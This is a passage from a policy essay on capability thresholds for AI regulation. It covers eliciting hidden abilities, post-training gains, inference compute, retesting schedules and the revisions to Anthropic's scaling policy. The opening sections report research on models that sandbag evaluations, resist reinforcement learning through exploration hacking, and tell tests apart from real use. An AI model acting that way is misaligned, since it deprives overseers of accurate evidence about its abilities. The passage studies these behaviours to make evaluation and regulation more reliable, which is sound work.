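But fine-tuning requires correct demonstrations, and for some tasks nobody can provide them. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating. In their experiments, training on a weaker model's demonstrations raised performance above the weaker model's level but often left it well short of the full hidden ability, however many demonstrations they used. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of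 Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

The shortage of demonstrations is worse for some thresholds than for others. Experts can demonstrate most of what a novice would need help with in a biology laboratory, although writing those demonstrations down would be dangerous. Automated AI research is harder to demonstrate because a single project might take a skilled team months, and there may be no agreed correct answer. Demonstrations could therefore run out well before models surpass people.

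Evaluators who can recognise good work but not produce it could use reinforcement learning, but they would have to assume that the model isn't resisting the training through exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning and found that the models could hide their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related tasks. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result shows that such resistance is possible but not that it would develop by itself.

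Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning may help when good demonstrations are missing. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports experiments with sandbagging models whose supervisors could not fully check the answers. The combination, much as Hubinger had suggested, reliably drew out the models' abilities in mathematics, science and programming. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, neither method was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to exploit errors in the supervisor's judgement, and fine-tuning fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

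This is the best available answer to the shortage of demonstrations, but it depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. A model that can tell may perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that models can often distinguish tests from real use, which is a similar skill. The experiments also used short, single-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. A research project would give a model many more opportunities to underperform unnoticed.

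For the most advanced abilities, evaluators may have to look inside the model, but they may need to know much less than the understanding requirement demands. Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by changing a model's activity along one direction at five layers, without having to explain how the model solves problems or what aims it has. If such methods worked on natural sandbagging, a developer could use them to show that a low score was genuine long before it could explain the model as a whole. The methods cannot yet be relied on for this, because they need examples of honest behaviour and have failed against a stronger defence.

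The circularity argument is therefore weak for abilities that people can demonstrate and stronger for those they can't. A rule could reflect this by accepting a low score only if evaluators had first trained the model on correct demonstrations of the tested task. If no such demonstrations exist, the developer would have to support the score with other evidence, such as a check of the model's internal activity, or accept the stricter tier.

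## Capability added after the measurement

A capability measurement can be accurate on the day of the test and too low six months later, even if the developer never repeats the main training run. Careful evaluators can avoid using a poor harness or too small a budget, but they cannot use a technique that nobody has invented yet. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call anything that improves a model after its initial training a post-training enhancement.

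### How a finished model improves

One way to add capability after the measurement is further fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on 118 gigabytes of carefully cleaned scientific papers. A fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters then outperformed the original 540-billion-parameter model on two difficult sets of problems.

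Better tools and agent software can make a model more capable without changing its parameters. Researchers connected GPT-4 to web search, technical documentation and laboratory equipment. When they asked the system to synthesise ibuprofen, it looked up the chemistry, planned a procedure and wrote code to run a laboratory robot. A test of GPT-4 by itself would not have measured this ability.

Users can also let a model reason for longer or have several copies work together. In Triframe, one of METR's harnesses, one copy suggests a strategy before each action, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Many of these setups rely on elaborate prompts, but an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* predicted in August 2025 that developers would train agents to cooperate instead.

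Finally, people can combine a model with other models, such as a verifier, which is trained to judge whether an answer is correct. On math word problems, a 6-billion-parameter model whose verifier chose the best of 100 answers did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.

Fine-tuning can change the mechanisms that the developer has explained. The other routes can leave those mechanisms intact but give the model inputs that nobody studied, such as messages from other copies or a week of its own notes. An explanation of how the model behaves in short conversations may not cover its behavior on these inputs.

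### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve different tasks. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score.

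Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then adds an enhancement with a gain of 5. The model now performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over a threshold of 10²⁶. But if the enhancement takes 1% of the original compute, the recorded total rises only to 3.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

The researchers estimated gains from published results rather than running their own experiments. Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The table gives some examples.

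| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Training it to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
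| An agent that explores several lines of work | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| A verifier that chooses among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000. At these prices, far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one.

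But the gains are usually narrow. The model that learned to use tools got no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for a particular test. By one method, fine-tuning on scientific papers and taking the most common of several answers had a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test. The researchers considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also suspected that combined enhancements bring diminishing returns, so a regulator cannot just multiply the gains together.

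The model in the worked example would therefore perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only on the tasks that the enhancement improves. Adding such gains to a compute count would require choosing which performance to measure, which is also the difficulty with effective compute.

Training compute still indicates how far post-training can take a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models before and after post-training. Before post-training, models often score lower than models from other families trained with less compute, but afterward the best attainable scores rise much more consistently with compute. This supports using compute to identify models with high potential, though a new technique could raise the best attainable scores at every level of compute.

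### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024 METR measured how much later work could improve particular models, partly to help evaluators decide how large a safety margin to allow. It gave agents 195 moderately easy tasks, such as programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions.

METR first kept the agent software basic and changed the version of GPT-4. It compared the base model, which had no post-training, with the original release and the June 2023 update. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to about 30%.

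METR then kept the June version and improved the software in stages. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally had the model generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best one. Together, these changes raised the success rate by 8 percentage points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best software improved performance about as much as OpenAI's post-training had.

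METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for agent tasks. If so, a trigger based on a test of GPT-4 straight after pre-training would have missed most of its ability as an agent, and a test of the June version would have missed much less.

But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, and it left out several obvious techniques. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, where developers may have left more room for improvement. On the other hand, METR chose some tasks because a similar agent had succeeded at them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

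### What later measurements add

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, soon showed that a new training method could still bring a large gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' compute.

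If the model in the worked example gained tenfold in this way, it would perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP while its recorded compute stayed below 3.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to thinking for longer, which counts of training compute leave out.

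The evidence on agent software is less consistent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose harnesses with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

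*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from these two products rather than from better models. METR's comparison is evidence against this for tasks a model does alone. But METR points out that people mostly use the products interactively and check the work as it goes, and its tests do not measure that kind of use.

Starace (2026) found much larger effects in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested five models with three harnesses on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only about 6. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures.

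On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness. The simplest harness had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also ran all the models with their reasoning mode off. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of agents and also concluded that the harness sometimes matters nearly as much as the model.

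Evaluators therefore cannot apply a harness effect measured on one model to another model. They also cannot assume that future harnesses will add little just because today's good ones perform similarly.

### Computation at the time of use

Inference is the computation a model performs when it answers a question or works on a task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training, counting both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

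effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude of inference

Under the rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. A model at a tenth of the EU threshold could therefore perform like one well above California's.

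The 0.7 comes from studies estimating that each extra order of magnitude of inference compute is worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. That range would place the same model anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

The rule also fails once further inference stops helping. In early 2025 Ord doubted that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference, though he noted that developers were quickly finding ways past such limits. McFadyen and colleagues later found that the point where improvement stops depends on the task and the model. On medical questions, all six models they tested had stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On command-line tasks, all six were still improving at 10 million. In advanced mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as their budgets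 grew. A plateau measured on one model is therefore poor evidence that its successor will level off at the same point.

Unlike extra training, extra inference has to be repeated for every task. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. This limit reduces the danger when harm requires a lot of work, as in automated AI research, but it helps much less when one success is enough, as with a working weapon design.

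The threshold rules do not count inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review published in September, examined the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code of practice. All three attach duties to training compute, not to inference. The sample is small and leaves out California and New York, but their thresholds also count training compute. The EU code requires large test budgets, but only from developers already subject to the rules.

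### What a rule on inference would have to measure

Adding inference compute to the training total would be the simplest approach, but the sum would be a poor measure of capability because even a very long attempt at a dangerous task would barely change it. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁹ FLOP on a task of 50 million tokens. That is roughly a millionth of the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP it might have taken to train.

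Counting all users together has the opposite problem. If customers ran a trillion tokens a day through the same model, their use alone would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days. The total would reflect the model's popularity, so a harmless chatbot would cross the threshold before a dangerous model with few users.

A rule could instead limit how much inference anyone may use on a single task without further checks. The regulator would have to define a task, which is difficult when a user can stop, save the results and continue the next day. It would also have to decide how to treat ten copies working in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among separate attempts works best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks that require the model to work in a persistent environment. The same number of tokens can therefore produce different abilities depending on how the user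 divides them.

The most informative measure would be a curve that shows how capability grows with inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report such a curve and describe how they ran the tests. The curve would indicate what almost anyone could do with the model at the low end and what a well-funded group could do at the high end. A regulator could then base the trigger on what the model can do at the budget of the people it worries about. But it would have to evaluate capability at that budget, and could no longer check the threshold by counting operations.

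Ord sees a more basic difficulty. Present thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use them. As a possible compromise, he suggests covering all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and those above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have trained them to benefit from a lot of inference. The developer would know before release whether the model qualified. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines. The lower level might also cover many models, since developers now routinely train them to reason.

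Someone would also have to collect the figures. Cloud companies and developers already measure use to bill for it, and Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference use technology already in commercial use. But that finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable. A user can spread requests over many accounts, and none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

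### Who answers for a later gain

Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the company that runs it, the person who uses it, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. These can be four separate parties. A rule that imposes duties only on the developer may miss the party that added the dangerous ability, but the party that added it may be unable to explain the model.

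If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is the best party to hold responsible. Davidson and colleagues note that the developer can monitor what customers send and receive, restrict features and limit how often customers use the model. Customers usually can't access the parameters, so they couldn't examine the internal computations even if the law required it. However, the customer may be the only one who knows what tools and other models it has connected to the model. A rule could therefore require customers to report substantial additions while keeping the developer responsible for explaining the model.

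Responsibility for later capability gains is harder to assign once people can download a model's weights (its parameters), because the developer can no longer see or stop what they do with the model. A developer held responsible for every later gain could hardly release any capable model, since nobody can predict what future techniques will add. But holding the developer responsible for none of these gains would let it release a model just below the threshold and leave others to add an improvement that everyone expected.

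A reasonable rule would hold the developer responsible for what skilled people could get the model to do with methods known or foreseeable at release. Anyone who later added a substantial ability and distributed the result would be responsible for that ability. The developer could publish its explanation of the model and its interpretability tools with the weights, so that others could comply without starting from scratch. The rule would not stop someone who intended harm and ignored it, which is another reason to put the main burden on the developer before release.

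The EU's usual threshold for holding modifiers responsible, a third of the original training compute, is too high to have much effect. The most compute-intensive enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used only about 10%. Some oppose stricter duties on modifiers, however. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, argue that governments should begin with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating modifiers directly.

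### Retesting and limits on modification

Retesting on a schedule means treating each measurement as valid for a limited time. METR did something similar in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Using an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, it judged that further development would also pose low risk if trends held, but said it could not rule out a sudden break.

Retesting on a schedule can also catch improvements that nobody reported, such as a better harness published by a third party. Evaluators can retest the unchanged base model on the same tasks with the best current tools and budgets. Any clear rise in the score then comes from the new tools and budgets, and how fast it rises indicates how soon to test again. However, gains made between tests go unmeasured until the next one.

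Retesting after an event avoids that wait if someone notices the event. METR checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for risky changes in what the model could access, its architecture and what its training rewarded, though it relied partly on information from OpenAI. A rule could list these changes as triggers for retesting, along with others such as a large increase in the token limit.

Deciding how large a change must be to require a new measurement is harder. Erben and colleagues warn that developers now update models so often that new models are difficult to tell from modified ones. A cut-off based on the compute used for the change would miss enhancements that need little compute. It would be better to check whether the score on a short, fixed set of tasks has moved by more than a stated amount. Publication of a powerful new technique should also require a new measurement, but a regulator or an outside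 evaluator would have to follow the research, since no single developer controls it.

The third remedy is to stop the model from changing between tests. A developer can withhold fine-tuning, restrict tools or cap the tokens available for a task, which keeps conditions of use close to those of the test. Such limits block useful work, because customers use the same enhancements to adapt a model to their needs. The limits are also weak once the weights are public. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive.

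The three remedies work well together for a hosted model. The developer could restrict major modifications until it has retested the model with them, and also repeat the tests on a schedule to catch what it missed. If a retest put the model over the threshold, the developer could withdraw the tools or longer reasoning that had raised the score while it worked on the explanation. It could not withdraw them from people who had downloaded the weights.

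## Gradual growth and the problem of placing a line

A tiered standard assumes that at some moment a model passes from one tier to the next. But developers release new models every few months, each somewhat more capable than the last and improving more in some skills than in others. There may be no single release at which anyone can say a dangerous ability arrived.

### Sudden successes and uneven skills

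Researchers once disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance while larger ones did well. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. If an answer counts only when every part of it is right, the score can stay near zero while the model's accuracy on each part climbs steadily.

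Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 0.1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 4%, at 95% it completes 21%, and at 99% it completes 74%. Some kinds of harm also depend on completing a long chain of steps, so the danger can rise steeply even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Evaluators who score each step are more likely to predict this rise than those who record only whether the model finished.

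The unevenness of models' abilities is a separate difficulty. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues outperformed experts on written biology tests but often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, applied its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to whole models as well as to safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels as sets of safeguards only, so that each dangerous ability could trigger its own safeguards. Under version 2.2 of the policy, for example, a model that could significantly help novices make weapons needed the ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft. A model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed only the protections against theft and an "affirmative case", in which the company would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

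In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from May 2025, suggested that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises.

Separate thresholds for each capability work well for safeguards, since a developer can filter questions about pathogens without restricting others. An understanding requirement is harder to divide by capability. Whatever might lead a model to deceive people may have little to do with the skill that put it over the threshold, so explaining that skill alone would not be enough. A regulator would probably have to base the standard of explanation for the whole model on its most dangerous ability.

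### How small steps escape a rule

Full testing is expensive, so a developer may want to repeat it only after a model has improved by a certain amount. Suppose full tests are due at a fourfold gain in effective compute, and each release multiplies effective compute by 1.3. The tests would never come due if the developer compared each release only with the previous one, but they would come due at the sixth release if it compared each one with the last fully tested model.

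| Releases since the last full test | Gain over the last fully tested model | Gain over the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

If the developer compares each release with the last model it fully tested, the sixth release passes the fourfold mark. If it compares each release with the previous one, no release passes the mark, and after twelve releases the developer would have a model with 23 times the effective compute of the starting point without having run a full test.

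This can happen without bad faith, because a developer that looks only at what is new in each release can conclude every time that little has changed. The same mistake could undermine an understanding requirement. A developer might explain one model thoroughly, argue that the next is nearly the same, and carry the old explanation forward until it no longer describes the model in use. The rule should therefore require comparing each model with the last one the developer actually explained.

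### What Anthropic compares

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small gains added up. Anthropic promised a new assessment if the model was "notably more capable," meaning that its gain on automated tests in risky subjects was at least fourfold, measured in effective compute, or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second test because it could not measure those improvements more precisely. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time.

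The two conditions would have been met at about the same time. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, and a fourfold gain takes six to seven months. At twice that pace, a fourfold gain would take about three months, and a developer that relied only on the calendar would test too late.

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by tracking performance on a weighted mix of datasets such as coding and science, but a mix can hide uneven growth. Suppose a model improves in three subjects as much as it would with twice the compute, and in a fourth as much as it would with 20 times the compute. The geometric mean is about 3.6, so the model would not need full testing, even if the fourth subject were the dangerous one. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question.

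The first version had also required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Tests were due at every fourfold gain, so the buffer would have left a 1.5-fold margin for error. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one subject to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

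Version 2 replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model would improve before the next round of tests. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready. This was reasonable given how little the company knew, but it left the size of the gap to one official's judgement.

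Version 3.4 contains no such number. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis under this version when it publicly deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Those earlier analyses can appear in system cards, so a system card can raise the baseline for the next release. A series of 1.3-fold steps could therefore occur without any release counting as significantly more capable.

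The damage is limited because Anthropic's regular risk reports also compare its public models with the thresholds themselves. The thresholds are fixed levels of ability, so gradual growth can delay the comparison but not prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that three to six months between reports is a long time when new models come out every two months. If each release brought a 1.3-fold gain, three releases in six months would compound to a 2.2-fold gain between reports.

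### How quickly a reading goes out of date

How often a developer needs to test depends on how fast models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that its 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, which suggests the 89-day figure was somewhat too short. Later estimates are close to four months. AISI calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

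AISI has had to revise its figures for hacking tasks further. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated a doubling time of about eight months, but by May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend. The much shorter doubling times that The Decoder reported from AISI's tests also depend on the token budget. The table converts each rate into growth over six months, the longest interval that Anthropic allows between risk reports.

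| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1-fold |
| Later estimates for METR's tasks | About 4 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking, late 2025 | About 8 months | 1.7-fold |
| AISI, hacking, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | 4- to 7-fold |
| AISI, hacking, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | 13- to 24-fold |

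Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon half as long as the threshold. Six months later, its successor would still be just below the threshold at METR's oldest rate or AISI's late-2025 estimate. At all the other rates, it would be above the threshold.

Single releases can depart from these averages. METR measured a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, so the time horizon more than doubled in one release. A schedule based on an average rate would therefore need to allow for a single release that makes several months' progress. Above 16 hours, METR no longer considers measurements from its current tasks reliable.

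### Deciding while in doubt

Developers have already had to place models on one side of a line without being sure which side was right. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, the company said it expected a substantial period in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

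In May 2025 Anthropic faced such a case with chemical and biological weapons, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the later rewrite of its policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company no longer felt it could make a good enough argument that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic reports that it could introduce the safeguards at reasonable cost, which made precaution practical here.

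In February 2026, Anthropic decided the next doubtful case differently. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, though a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic therefore did not have to make the affirmative case, but it still published the sabotage report it had promised for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

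That promise is a good way to handle an unclear threshold. The duty began before the threshold was reached, so less depended on a single subjective judgement. The baseline was one named model, so small increases in capability would add up.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, having said it would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

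OpenAI thus took 25 days to resolve the kind of doubt that Anthropic could not resolve in nine months. A likely reason is that evaluators can test hacking entirely in software, while the best evidence about biological weapons comes from slow laboratory work. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity on 5 February, also as a precaution, so it went from one level to the next in about seven months.

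### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after its statement about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. It had hoped that each threshold would be a clear moment when it could present its evidence and urge other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which they had clearly approached some thresholds but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. It could still adopt safeguards itself, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

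Anthropic's two further reasons are that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

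Version 3 keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer prescribes lists of controls for future levels, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid". It describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and lets the developer choose how to support that argument. This approach has some appeal for an understanding requirement, because a list of interpretability methods written today might be obsolete by the time it applied. But a regulator would still need a trigger for when the argument is due, and someone would have to judge whether it is good enough.

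Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for AI research with one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The company removed AI R&D-4 and kept the higher threshold, then defined as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. It also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case, although it recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold, and its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

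Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after saying it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached it. The timing looks convenient, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky argues that the original policy rested on a mistaken assumption, which he and others had shared, that a single "risk line" would come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risks, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He now expects a long grey zone in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He thinks a company that paused alone in that zone would appear to be raising a false alarm.

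He also describes how the thresholds affected judgement inside Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, of little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he believes it can be honest about risk more easily when an unwelcome finding no longer automatically has such severe consequences.

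In Karnofsky's experience, requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 standard led many parts of the company to cooperate on filters that he thinks it would not otherwise have built. The next level seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline was distant. An understanding requirement could leave staff in the same position if it demanded a complete explanation that no current method can provide.

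Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but later came to view it more favourably. They accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the risk reports because these cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they warn that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their promises without adding similar reports. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

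That last point is central to Mowshowitz's criticism. He argues that fixed levels were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic had to do what it had promised or admit that it had not. A company that only has to make a strong argument, and judges that argument itself, can always satisfy itself if enough is at stake. He sympathises with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any. In a companion post, *A Matter of Trust*, he nevertheless approves of Anthropic admitting the change before it had to act on it.

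Mowshowitz also objects to the distance between the remaining thresholds. He quotes estimates by two AI models that AI was speeding up AI research by about 9% or 30%, and bets that the true figure is higher. He wanted a threshold between that level and the 100% speedup required by the automated-R&D threshold. The estimates are weak evidence, but later events support his point. Anthropic declared the automated-R&D threshold met in November, less than nine months after the rewrite, and version 3.4 still had no intermediate tier for research speed. That version did include an earlier category for models that could sabotage work inside an AI company, but Anthropic's own plan for that category was mainly to describe the risk in its reports.

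Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026) reports, from an interview in Time, that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a threshold that forces a halt, danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm. This is the strongest reason to keep some fixed lines even if they are partly arbitrary, because crossing one still obliges someone to stop and look.

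Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that specifying sharp thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard, and that it is better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law. Hubinger proposed the graduated understanding standard in 2023. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, he wrote that the case for policies like Anthropic's always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

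Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is the best evidence in this dispute, because he was there and the account is unflattering to his employer. He takes it as a reason to remove the automatic consequences of crossing a threshold, but it is at least as good a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed one. An understanding requirement would then stay in force, but the company that would have to meet it would no longer decide the doubtful cases.

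## Comparing the triggers, setting a margin and combining them

Training compute and capability evaluations go wrong in different ways, so a rule that uses both can correct some of the errors of each.

| | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer can measure it | Before training, as an estimate | Once it has a working model |
| Who can check it | A cloud provider, without seeing the model | Evaluators with access to the model, preferably to a version with few safeguards |
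| How someone can game it | Distil a larger model, or move effort into post-training and inference | Use weak prompts and small budgets, or choose convenient tests |
| How it drifts | Better algorithms let stronger models stay under the same threshold | Models outgrow the tests, and better tools make old scores too low |
| Random error | About 1.4-fold between two ways of counting | About 2.2-fold in either direction for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon |
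| Poor elicitation | No effect | Lowers the score |
| Sandbagging | No effect | Lowers the score, perhaps without leaving evidence |
| Later gains | Mostly uncounted | Uncounted until the next test |

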